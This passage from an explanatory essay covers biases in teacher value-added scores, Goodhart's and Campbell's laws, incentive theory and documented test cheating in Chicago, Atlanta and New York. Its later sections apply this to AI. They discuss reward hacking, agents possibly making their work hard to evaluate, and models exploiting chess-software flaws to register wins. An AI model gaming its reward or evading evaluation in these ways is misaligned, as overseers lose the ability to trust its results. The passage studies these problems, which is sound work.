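They also compared models with different controls. Forecast bias was about 66 percent for a model that adjusted only for grade and year, and 45 percent for one that used every control except past test scores. Adjusting for each student's earlier mathematics and English scores and little else reduced it to about 5 percent. Adding tax records on parents' income and other family traits made almost no further difference. This supports SAS's view that past scores already reflect most of what family background would add, at least on average and in one large city.

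If the teachers of honors classes never teach ordinary ones, the method cannot detect whether their scores are too high, even when they move. It also assumes that the students are not changing at the same time as the staff. If a neighborhood is getting richer, the school may attract both better teachers and better-prepared children, and the teachers would get credit for the children's preparation as well as their own teaching.

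### The dispute over North Carolina

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, applied the same method to North Carolina and got nearly the same result. With an adjustment for each school and year, the ratio was 1.030 there and 0.957 in New York. He then checked the assumption about students by replacing their current scores with those from the year before, when the teachers in question had not yet taught them. If the assumption held, predicted improvement in the staff would be unrelated to these earlier scores, but each point of predicted improvement went with earlier scores that were 0.144 points higher, with a standard error of 0.021. Chetty and colleagues confirmed the pattern in New York, and another team found it in Los Angeles.

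Rothstein concluded that much of the problem came from missing classrooms. The main New York analysis left out teachers who had no score from other years, along with their students. Better-prepared students tend to get stronger teachers, so leaving out a strong teacher's class lowers both the staff average and the student average. The two averages then move together even if the teacher had no effect on the students. When Rothstein put these classrooms back and gave their teachers an average score, the ratio fell to around 0.85.

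In their reply, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) rejected both criticisms. They argued that the check on earlier scores produces false alarms because the same test results can enter both sides of the comparison. A good year across a whole school, for example, raises both the fourth-graders' scores and the value-added scores of the fifth-grade teachers they will have next. In New York, leaving out teachers who had taught the same students the year before cut the link with earlier scores from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052. The estimate of forecast bias did not change significantly.

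They also objected to treating every teacher without a score as average, which adds error to the measure of how the staff changed and lowers the ratio. In New York schools and grades with no missing teachers, the ratio was 0.990. Rothstein answered that these make up less than a third of the total, and that this estimate lacked the school-by-year adjustment used elsewhere.

Rothstein's best evidence against the false-alarm explanation is that staff changes in North Carolina also correlated with students' race, school-lunch eligibility and other traits that no teacher could have influenced. But this link disappeared when he included all the classrooms, and Chetty and colleagues found no similar link in New York using parents' income. The dispute is therefore largely about how to handle the missing teachers, and a ratio anywhere from about 0.85 to 1 seems defensible. Before the New York study,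 Rothstein had considered anything from 0.6 to 1 plausible, so the method ruled out the worst cases.

Even the lower figure sounds reassuring, but it describes an average. To see what it means for individuals, let T again be the variance of true effects and L the variance of lasting errors from sorting. If those errors are unrelated to how good the teachers are, then:

ratio = T ÷ (T + L)

If the ratio is 0.85, L is about 18 percent of T. In the running example, where teachers typically differ from the average by 2 points, sorting would typically push a score up or down by about 0.8 points, year after year. Rothstein's range for L is 10 to 35 percent of T. The high end applies if stronger teachers tend to get harder students, as one study of North Carolina found.

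He calculates that at a ratio of 0.85, more than a quarter of the teachers who score in the bottom tenth don't belong there, even without random error. With a realistic amount of random error and three years of data, the share is nearly half.

### Giving out classes by lottery

Randomly assigning teachers to classes avoids the argument about why teachers move. Kane and Staiger published such an experiment from Los Angeles in 2008. Kane and other colleagues published a larger one, from six districts, in 2013 as part of the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded. In both, the researchers estimated teachers' value-added scores from ordinary school records, randomly assigned classes to teachers within each school, and checked whether the earlier scores predicted the results of those classes.

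On average, the scores predicted the differences found in the experiments. The central estimates suggested little bias, but the experiments were too small to settle the question. According to Rothstein, the ratio of actual to predicted differences had standard errors of about 0.2 or more, so an estimate of 1 would be hard to tell apart from 0.7. Chetty and colleagues note that the confidence intervals included forecast bias of up to 50 percent in some cases.

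Small samples were one reason, and another was noncompliance, meaning that some students did not end up with the teacher the lottery had given them. Suppose one teacher raises scores by 4 points more than another, but a fifth of each class list ends up in the other teacher's room. The two lists will then differ by only 2.4 points. Researchers can recover the 4 by dividing by 0.6, but that also makes the standard error two-thirds larger. The correction can't replace the scores of students who leave the school, and if one teacher's list loses more of its struggling students than the other's, the groups are no longer comparable.

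These lotteries also took place within schools, so they can show whether a model correctly ranks teachers in the same school, but not whether it fairly compares teachers in different schools. Districts that rank all their teachers on one list are comparing them across schools. The New York study helps only partly, since about five times as many teachers changed grades within a school each year as moved to another school in the district.

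Admission lotteries provide better evidence on comparisons between schools. Rothstein cites a Boston study by Joshua Angrist and colleagues that used lotteries to test value-added scores for whole schools rather than individual teachers. The ratio was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.08, and a more powerful test rejected the hypothesis that the scores were unbiased. A teacher's score on a citywide list can have the same bias.

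### Students who leave the data

Even with a perfect lottery, students who never take the final test can distort a teacher's score. In the invented class of five students, the average gap between actual and predicted scores was +3. With the same teaching, the average would have been +6 if Dev, who scored 9 points below his prediction, had dropped the course a month before the exam, or +0.75 if Ana had left instead.

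Statistical methods can often make up for a missing score from an earlier year. A missing final score is harder to make up for, since the student may be absent because the year went badly. A high-school algebra teacher can look excellent if the weakest students switch to an easier course, while a colleague who persuades such students to stay gets a lower score for it.

The amount of missing data is substantial. Rothstein began with about 8.6 million North Carolina test records. After he removed special-education classes, very small classes and students with missing scores, 7.1 million remained, and he could link only 79 percent of those to a valid teacher. He therefore could not use about a third of the original records to estimate teachers' effects.

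### Where the two sides agree

The economists never agreed on method, and some served as experts on opposing sides in court, but their estimates are close. Chetty and colleagues point out that about 96 percent of the measured differences between teachers are real by their own estimate, 93 percent by Rothstein's estimate with an adjustment for earlier scores, and 86 percent by his estimate with all classrooms included. Both sides also regard students' scores from the previous year as the most important control.

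For a policy that affects many teachers, it matters little which of these figures is right. If forecast bias is 10 percent, a district that selects teachers by value-added score will gain 10 percent less than it expected. Chetty and colleagues say this is not critical to whether such a policy is worthwhile, and they are right about average gains.

Both sides also accept that following teachers when they move does not directly measure the bias in an individual teacher's score. Chetty and colleagues allow that this bias could be larger than Rothstein suggests. A ratio of exactly 1 would not rule out bias, because errors can offset each other. In the running example, suppose sorting typically shifts scores by 0.6 points, and the correlation between these errors and teachers' true effects is −0.3, because stronger teachers tend to get harder classes. The ratio is then 1. The model correctly predicts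 the results of staff changes on average but is wrong about particular teachers. Those it underrates are often the ones who took on the hardest students.

Koedel and Betts also warn that bias measured before jobs depend on the scores may understate the bias afterwards. Their data came from a district that did not use the scores to evaluate anyone. Once jobs are at stake, whoever draws up the class lists can help or harm a teacher by choosing the students.

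### The same error in an AI's training data

An AI system that made a school district's decisions to optimize outcomes would learn from records of what the district did and what happened next. Counselors, principals and parents made those earlier decisions, and many of their reasons are not in the records. Statisticians call the resulting error confounding, which occurs when a hidden cause affects both who gets a treatment and how they do afterwards. Nonrandom sorting of students among teachers is one example.

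In a hypothetical district, 1,000 students all scored 50 last year and look identical in the database. 200 of them have just had a crisis at home, which the school counselors know about but nobody has recorded. Without extra help, these students would score 42 this year and the others 52. A tutoring program with 200 places adds 4 points for anyone who takes part, and the counselors sensibly give 160 of the places to students in crisis.

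| | Students in crisis | Other students | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored | 160, scoring 46 | 40, scoring 56 | 48.0 |
| Not tutored | 40, scoring 42 | 760, scoring 52 | 51.5 |

An AI that compares the two groups will conclude that tutoring lowers scores by 3.5 points. If it cancels the program, 200 students lose 4 points each. It will also stop receiving data on tutoring, so nothing in later records will correct the mistake.

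The usual remedies don't help here. Adjusting for last year's score changes nothing, because everyone had the same one. Using a million students instead of a thousand would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would still be −3.5. Testing the AI on records it has not seen, a standard check in machine learning, would not reveal the error. Tutored students score lower in those records too, because the same counselors chose them. The AI would therefore predict scores accurately and still be wrong about what would happen without tutoring.

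Rothstein's falsification test would also miss the problem, because the crises are new and so tutoring this year does not predict last year's scores. The approach of Chetty and colleagues would do better. Suppose the tutors leave one year for reasons unrelated to the students, and the next group of students is similar. The grade's average falls from 50.8 to 50.0. A fifth of the students had been getting tutoring, so the estimated effect per tutored student is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 points, which is correct. But if the district had moved the tutors because the students were already improving, this comparison would also fail.

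### What it costs to randomize

The district could measure the effect of tutoring more reliably by using a lottery. Suppose it takes the 200 students whom the counselors chose and tutors 100 of them, picked at random. Each half will include about 80 students in crisis. The tutored half will average about 48 and the other half about 44, so the comparison correctly shows that tutoring adds about 4 points, without anyone recording what is happening at home.

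The drawback is that 100 students, most of them in crisis, miss out on tutoring. If a single student's score varies by chance as much as in the earlier examples, the estimate will have a standard error of about 1.5 points, for a likely range of 1 to 7. The district could withhold tutoring from only 20 students, but it would then know less about what to offer the next group. The standard error would be about 2.5 points and the likely range −1 to 9, so the result would not even establish that tutoring helps.

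A lottery is easiest to defend when there are too few places. If the counselors recommend 300 students for 200 places, 100 will miss out whatever the district does. Even then, a lottery ignores differences in need that the counselors could have considered. The district could guarantee places for the most urgent cases and draw lots among the rest, but it would learn nothing about how well tutoring works for the students who need it most.

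Randomizing class lists has a similar drawback, because it stops principals from sending struggling readers to the best reading teacher. That practice complicates the statistics but probably helps those children. Some decisions can't be randomized between individuals at all. No district could fire a random half of its low-scoring teachers to see how their students fared. It could introduce a new dismissal rule in some randomly chosen schools before others, but a trial in 20 schools would provide closer to 20 observations than to one for each of their thousands of students.

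Staff also have to follow the lottery results. A counselor who learns that a distressed child lost the lottery will look for a way around it, and may be right to. If the AI's records show only who received tutoring, and not who won the lottery and who was let in afterwards, the counselors' private knowledge will again influence the data.

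## Why rewarding a measure changes what it measures

Noise and sorting distort value-added scores even when the scores have no consequences. When pay or jobs depend on the scores, teachers and principals also have a reason to change how they work, and high scores may become a weaker sign of good teaching. Social scientists described this problem decades before districts rated teachers with value-added models, and much of their theory applies equally to AI systems that developers train or evaluate with a score.

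### Two laws from the 1970s

The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort whatever it monitors. This is now called Campbell's law. Campbell acknowledged in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some cities judged their police by the share of crimes they solved, and officers could raise that share by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he had probably not committed, so the pressure to solve more crimes damaged sentencing as well as the crime statistics.

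Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of learning as long as teachers aimed at general competence. He expected them to lose that value and distort teaching once high scores became the goal.

The economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar conclusion from banking data. His 1975 paper *Problems of Monetary Management* proposed that a stable pattern in data usually breaks down once policymakers rely on it to control something. This is Goodhart's law, which he calls a "jocular footnote" in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). His research at the Bank of England had found a stable relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for replacing direct limits on lending with control through interest rates. Banks then competed for deposits by offering higher interest, and the money supply grew much faster than the relationship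 predicted. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, remained predictable.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that Campbell was concerned with people who exploit a measure, while Goodhart was concerned with predictions that fail when the rules change. Goodhart's problem can arise without anyone cheating. People often combine the two laws in a phrase from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is too strong as a general rule, since a measure can get worse and still be useful. Neither law can be used to estimate how much worse a measure will get.

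### A job with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used the dispute over paying teachers by test scores as one of the main examples for their model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both sides could be right, because a bonus affects which tasks teachers work on as well as how hard they work.

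In the model, a school can measure a teacher's work on basic skills, with some error, but not the work on higher-order thinking. In simpler letters than theirs, the best bonus for each unit of measured performance is:

b = (M − kU) ÷ (1 + R)

M is the value of a little more work on tested skills, and U is the value of a little more work on untested ones. The teacher gives up k units of untested work for each extra unit of tested work. R grows with the noise in the score and the teacher's dislike of risk.

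Suppose M and U are both 1. If k is 0.5 and the score has no noise, the best bonus is 0.5. If noise raises R to 1, the best bonus falls to 0.25, so bonuses should be smaller when scores are unreliable, even if nobody games them. If k is 1, each gain in tested work reduces untested work by the same amount, and the best bonus is zero. But k can be negative. If teaching children to read well makes it easier to teach them to think, a bonus for reading encourages both, and the best bonus is larger.

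Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the measure is perfectly accurate. Their example is a builder whose client can measure how fast the work is done but not how carefully. They assume that a careless job is worthless and that the builder finds working fast and working carefully equally tiring. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the builder to put all of their effort into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favor speed or care and can follow the client's wishes.

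This result holds only if people will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think that is realistic, and assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. A fixed wage would achieve little with someone who works only for the bonus. Another solution is to divide the job, so that one teacher earns bonuses for teaching basic skills and a colleague on a fixed salary teaches the rest.

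### The same problem for AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. Reward hacking is gaming by an AI system of the signal that developers use to train or score it. Their main result starts from four assumptions: good work has more than one quality, the evaluation covers only some of these qualities, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has limited resources. An agent then divides its effort as if each quality had the following weight:

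- measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's true value, r is the reward for it, and λ (lambda) is the share of the agent's behavior that comes from the reward rather than from the goal itself. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation.

They prove that unmeasured qualities get less effort than they would in the best plan, the one with the highest total value. The proof assumes that each extra bit of effort on a quality adds less than the one before. An agent therefore spreads its effort so that the last bit spent on each quality is worth the same by the agent's own weights. Unmeasured qualities have the lowest weights relative to their true values. If the agent gave one of them as much effort as the best plan does, it would have to give every measured quality more than the best plan does,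 because those have relatively higher weights. This is impossible because the total would exceed the agent's resources.

For example, suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The best plan is an even split, which makes each quality about 0.71 and the total 1.41. Now suppose a reward for the first quality drives 80 percent of the agent's behavior, with r and w both equal to 1. The weights on the two qualities are then 1 and 0.2, so the agent spends 0.96 of its effort on the first and 0.04 on the second. The qualities become 0.98 and 0.20, and the total falls to 1.18.

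The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ. The last three columns give the change from the best plan.

| Behavior driven by reward | Effort on measured quality | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 61% | +10% | −12% | −1% |
| 50% | 80% | +26% | −37% | −5% |
| 80% | 96% | +39% | −72% | −17% |
| 100% | 100% | +41% | −100% | −29% |

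Going from 80 to 100 percent raises measured quality by less than 3 percentage points and lowers total value by more than 12. An evaluator who can see only measured quality would still prefer the last row.

### When the loss is small

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug." Some loss does remain under their assumptions, but it is very small when an agent mostly pursues the goal itself. If the reward drives only 20 percent of the agent's behavior, total value falls by less than 1 percent.

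The loss also shrinks when measured and unmeasured work support each other. Suppose a quarter of the effort on the first quality also counts toward the second, as when practice for an essay exam helps students argue better in general. With 80 percent of its behavior driven by the reward, the agent now spends all its effort on the first quality, but total value is only about 2 percent below the best possible, instead of 17 percent. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion but note that some remains unless the links are perfect.

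The theorem compares the outcome under the reward with an ideal plan, not with the outcome without a reward. The model assumes that the agent always puts in the same total effort. But a bonus may lead a teacher to work more, and in the example with no spillover, about 44 percent more effort would make up for dividing effort badly. The assumption is also doubtful for an AI system that learned its job largely through rewards, since without them it might do the job badly or not at all.

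The distortion arises because real scores omit some qualities or give them the wrong weight. A district that can't observe curiosity, for example, can't easily add it to the score. Reducing many qualities to one number isn't enough to cause the distortion, since a single score that gave every quality its true weight would lead the agent to the best plan.

Wang and Huang hope to predict distortions before developers release an agent by dividing each quality's effective weight by its true value. If human raters reward pleasant answers more than accurate ones, this ratio will be higher for pleasantness, and the agent will tend to flatter. They take a ratio below 1 to mean that a quality will get too little effort, but that isn't always true, because how the ratios compare with each other matters more. If the reward in the earlier example were 0.9 instead of 1, the ratio for the measured quality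 would be 0.92, yet that quality would still get 95 percent of the effort.

They also argue that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that somebody needs to check. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check, counting the tools themselves, and 20 tools create 210. If a team doubled its checks from 20 to 40 as the number of tools doubled, its coverage would still fall from 36 to 19 percent. These figures may overstate the danger, because many of the unchecked interactions may hardly matter.

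Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent may gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it better. For instance, it might produce output too complicated for the evaluator to follow. A more capable agent could then produce worse results for people even though its goals had not changed. They give a partial argument for the conjecture but no complete proof.

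### Four ways for a measure to fail

Neglect of unmeasured work is only one way a measure can stop tracking its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

The regressional variant is the optimizer's curse again, and it applies to a district's top-rated teachers as well as to policies. Similarly, if a program writes 100 answers and submits the one an automated grader marks highest, that answer will tend to be overrated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure.

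In the extremal variant, pursuing a high score creates conditions in which the score no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. Classes that do slightly more test practice may learn slightly more, but this doesn't show that a class doing only test practice would. An AI grader trained on answers of 100 to 400 words may learn to give longer answers higher marks, and then give its highest mark to a rambling answer of 5,000 words.

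In the causal variant, someone intervenes in a way that raises the measure without advancing the goal. A teacher who coaches students in general test-taking skills can raise their scores on every test without teaching them any more mathematics. An AI system might find that students who often log in to the homework website get better grades, and then send reminders that increase logins but not learning.

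In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the closest to Campbell's law. In schools, the clearest example is a teacher who changes students' answers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told AI models to beat a strong chess program, and the models often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

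The damage depends partly on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Maier and colleagues, drawing on other researchers' mathematical results, explain that choosing the very highest scores still works if huge errors are rarer than huge differences in true quality. If huge errors are more common, the highest scores eventually consist mostly of error, and selecting for still higher scores achieves nothing or even makes the true outcome worse.

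Maier and colleagues argue that the worst case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They add that nobody can calculate the breaking point in advance, so developers need to limit how hard they optimize. The first claim is weaker, because researchers have proved the underlying results only for particular statistical distributions, and not knowing how large the errors are is no evidence that they are of the worst kind. The second is more convincing, although a developer who can't calculate the breaking point may still be able to notice it.

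### Forecasts that change the outcome

Acting on a forecast can make it wrong even if nobody games anything. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that influence the outcome they predict. Say 40 percent of a group of students would drop out without help, and the district gives more help when it expects more dropouts. Each point in the forecast lowers the actual rate by half a point:

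actual dropout rate = 40 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 40 percent leads to a rate of 20 percent. If the district retrains its model on that result and forecasts 20 percent for the next, similar group, it gives less help and the rate is 30 percent. A forecast of 30 percent then leads to 25 percent, and repeated retraining settles at a forecast of about 26.7 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because it is accurate once people have acted on it. They also work out when repeated retraining will reach a stable forecast. It would not if each percentage point in the forecast lowered the rate by a full percentage point, because the forecasts would then alternate between 40 and 0 percent.

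An inaccurate forecast can be more useful than an accurate one. At the stable point, where the forecast is accurate, 26.7 percent of students drop out. If the district forecast 40 percent every year, it would be wrong every year, but only 20 percent would drop out. The extra help costs money, so the district may not want to forecast that high. But it has to choose between accuracy and influence, a distinction that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also draws.

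Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, as when a school gives up on students who a model predicts will fail. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which finds existing patterns, from steering, which changes people's behavior. An AI system that a district judges only by its accuracy could score well through either one.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that performative prediction is not just Goodhart's law under a new name. The dropout example supports this, since the district cares about the dropout rate itself and isn't using it as a proxy. But the theory also covers people who change their behavior to get a better score from a model. A value-added model fitted to records from before the scores had consequences may therefore describe teaching and class lists that have since changed.

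### Measurable goals across a whole society

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this problem could affect all of society. He expects machine learning to increase people's ability to "get what we can measure," which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe." AI systems would become very good at pursuing measurable stand-ins for social goals, while the goals remained hard to measure.

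Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by improving the measures and restricting the worst abuses. As the systems grow more complex, people would need AI to do that work too, and would have to judge its success by another measure. Eventually, the combined effect of many systems, each pursuing a simple goal, would work against any large attempt to fix the problem.

One objection to Christiano's argument is that institutions have always relied on imperfect measures and have often corrected them. In 2015, for example, Congress dropped federal pressure to rate teachers by test scores after several years of public dispute. But teachers could explain what the scores missed, and officials could understand their explanations. Christiano's argument depends on AI improving the pursuit of measurable goals faster than it improves people's ability to judge everything else. If AI also became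 good at explaining what a measure leaves out, the argument would be much weaker.

### What is wrong with a proxy

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that simple metrics can distort people's values, a process he calls value capture. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that replacing a complex value with a number often goes wrong, but asks when a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

Neth starts from a mathematical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy covers only some of the features that matter. Maximizing the proxy eventually pushes every other feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used for those features could raise the proxy instead. That isn't always bad, since the lowest level may be tolerable or the gains in the features the proxy covers may outweigh the losses.

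He therefore adds two conditions. Maximizing the proxy will miss the best possible outcome if every such outcome includes more than the minimum of some feature the proxy omits. Maximizing it will leave people worse off than they are now if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and the harm from losing it would outweigh any possible gain.

In one of Neth's examples, two features matter equally, but the proxy measures only one. If there are 3 units of each at the start, maximizing the proxy leaves about 4.25 units of the measured feature and none of the other, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If there are 2 units of each, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. By the same logic, a school that teaches both tested and untested skills well can lose more from maximizing test scores than a school that teaches neither well.

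Neth's theorems describe what happens in the long run, and a proxy may do a lot of good before then. His most practical suggestion is to pursue the best available proxy and stop when things start to get worse. This requires a way to detect the decline, and as Neth points out, the harm may be delayed or have other causes. A district that watches only its state test scores won't know when to stop, because those scores may still be rising when things get worse.

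## How schools and teachers gamed the measures

Ways of raising test scores range from crimes to ordinary decisions about who teaches what. Most of the evidence on them comes from systems that rewarded or penalized whole schools. Those systems were common before most districts used value-added scores to judge individual teachers.

### Altered answers in Chicago

In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students reached national norms in reading. It also began holding back students in certain grades who scored too low. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classes where staff had tampered with the results, using the city's test records from 1993 to 2000, which included every student's answer to every question.

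They looked first for score jumps that later vanished. Real knowledge mostly lasts, so it is suspicious when a class leaps ahead one year and the same students fall back the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest), did the same for those students' gain a year later, and combined the two:

swing = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

"Rotten Apples", a 2003 study of cheating by Chicago teachers, uses an indicator that flags classes whose students make large test-score gains one year and small gains the next. Each class's gain is ranked against other classes' on a scale from 0 to 1. The indicator adds the square of this year's rank to the square of one minus next year's rank, and a higher total is more suspicious. A class ranked 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71. A class that goes from 0.95 to 0.60, as a good teacher's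 might, gets 1.06.

Jacob and Levitt also looked for improbable answers. They estimated how likely each student was to choose each answer, then searched every class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance, since a teacher in a hurry may correct the same run of questions for many students. Ten bright students all getting the first five questions right means little, but it is suspicious when fifteen students in a weak class all get the last five right, because those are usually the hardest. The researchers also checked for answers that were unusually alike across the class, and for students who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

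Suspicious answers and large score swings can each have innocent causes, but in honest classes the two should be nearly unrelated. That was true across most of the Chicago data. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, however, the share with large swings jumped, and Jacob and Levitt counted the excess as cheating. For example, suppose a district has 1,000 classes, and 3 of the 50 with the most suspicious answers should have large swings by chance. If 14 do, the excess is 11, or 1.1 percent of all classes.

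In Chicago, the excess was 1.1 to 2.1 percent of classes on any one test, depending on the cutoffs. Jacob and Levitt estimated that at least 4 to 5 percent of classes had serious cheating on one or more of the four yearly tests.

The district let them check the method in 2002 by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the regular exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows average reading gains since the previous year, in points on the test's scale.

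| Type of class | Gain on regular test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain only | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and math) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, both groups with suspicious answers lost more than half their gains, while classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept theirs. Some teachers had therefore raised scores a great deal without tampering. The retest can't show whether their students had learned more in general, because it was the same kind of exam, and a class drilled for it would also have kept its gains.

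Cheating increased in low-achieving classes after the 1996 reforms. Jacob and Levitt attribute increases of about 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points to the two policies, compared with an average cheating rate of 1.1 percent per test. Cheating did not change significantly in stronger classes, which faced little risk of sanctions under either policy. The threat of replacing staff seems to have been enough to increase cheating, since the district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during those years.

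### Atlanta

Georgia's investigators had the answer sheets, and a scanner can detect erased pencil marks. After the 2009 state tests, the testing company counted how many answers in each class had been changed from wrong to right. It flagged classes whose counts were more than three standard deviations above the state average. Wilson, Bowers and Hyde (2011) report in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* that more than a fifth of classes were flagged in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of the state.

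The investigators put the odds of a class exceeding the threshold by chance at 1 in 370. At that rate, about 54 of every 20,000 honest classes would exceed it, so a single flag is weak evidence against a teacher. But many Atlanta classes were 20 to 50 standard deviations above average, which chance can't plausibly explain.

Wilson and colleagues, whom the governor had appointed, used the erasures mainly to decide where to look. They conducted over 2,100 interviews and concluded that staff had cheated in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They implicated 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed. They recommended no further action at several schools with only limited statistical evidence.

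At Parks Middle School, the share of eighth-graders who met the state's math standard rose from 24 to 86 percent in a new principal's first year. A teacher there admitted opening the sealed tests with a razor blade, copying them and melting the plastic back together with a lighter. Other staff joined him in changing answers. The testing coordinator would not allow cheating, so the principal found ways to get him out of the building, once by taking him to a retirement lunch. Scanners flagged 89.5 percent of the school's classes in 2009. A year later, after press coverage and with state observers in some Atlanta schools, they flagged 4 percent.

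Wilson and colleagues blamed the cheating on the district's targets for schools and a "culture of fear" in which the district punished people who reported it. Prosecutors later charged 35 educators. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that 21 pleaded guilty, two died before trial, and a jury convicted 11 of the remaining 12 of racketeering in April 2015. The last five defendants avoided prison by apologizing and giving up their appeals.

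### Scores just above the pass mark in New York

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, are scored from 0 to 100, and for years the cutoffs for diploma credit were 55 and 65. Teachers graded the exams at their own schools, and state rules required them to regrade math and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford University, notes that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English and 14 times as likely in history.

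Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimated how many scores teachers had inflated. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks, extended it to the scores near them, and compared it with the actual scores. If the curve predicts 1,000 students just below a pass mark and there are only 560, with about 440 too many at or just above it, then teachers probably inflated 44 percent of the near misses. That was the average rate they estimated in a sample of 1.6 million New York City exams from 2004 to 2010. The inflated scores made up about 6 percent of all the exams.

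After newspapers reported the pattern in 2011, the state banned the second grading. The city then moved grading to central sites, starting with about half of its high schools. The table shows the percentage of scores just below the 65-point cutoff that teachers inflated on the June exams.

| Year and rules | Schools with central grading from 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, second grading allowed | 73 | 62 |
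| 2011, second grading banned | 17 | 13 |
| 2012, central grading in the first group | 0 | 12 |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that local grading made the inflation possible, but the teachers don't seem to have done it for their own benefit. They inflated 60 percent of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before the two main accountability systems existed, and 42 percent after both were in place. Schools with poor ratings inflated about as often as schools with good ones. In an experiment that offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for better results, those schools inflated 41 percent of near misses and the others inflated 44 percent. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing.

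Inflating scores out of kindness helped some students and harmed others. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. Some students who would otherwise have retaken the introductory course moved on without a solid grasp of the material.

### Tampering that leaves too little evidence

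Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering honest classes' answers on a computer. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the change only 4 percent of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it still detected fewer than 60 percent of cases. A poor class with a few corrected answers often looks average. The method wrongly flagged about 2 percent of simulated classes in which an excellent teacher had produced equally large gains.

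Erasure analysis misses answers that teachers give away by tone of voice or by pointing, as some did in Atlanta, because a child who marks the right answer the first time leaves no erasure. The New York method detects only inflation concentrated around a pass mark. If graders added three points to every exam, the score curve would stay smooth and the method would find nothing.

For these reasons, estimates of cheating are usually minimums. They also leave out everything a school can do to raise scores without breaking a rule.

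### Raising scores within the rules

The simplest legal way to raise scores is to teach more of what the test covers. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) compared Chicago's results after 1996 with its earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. Math and reading scores on the city's high-stakes test rose sharply, but younger students made no comparable gains on a low-stakes state test. An analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort on test day. Schools also shifted attention away from science and social studies, which counted for less.

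Pass marks give schools a reason to concentrate on students near them. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared Chicago students tested just after new accountability rules took effect with similar students tested just before. Scores rose in the middle of the range, but the lowest-achieving students did not gain. Jacob and Levitt found a similar pattern in cheating, with staff most likely to alter answers for students between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, who were close to the standard that determined probation.

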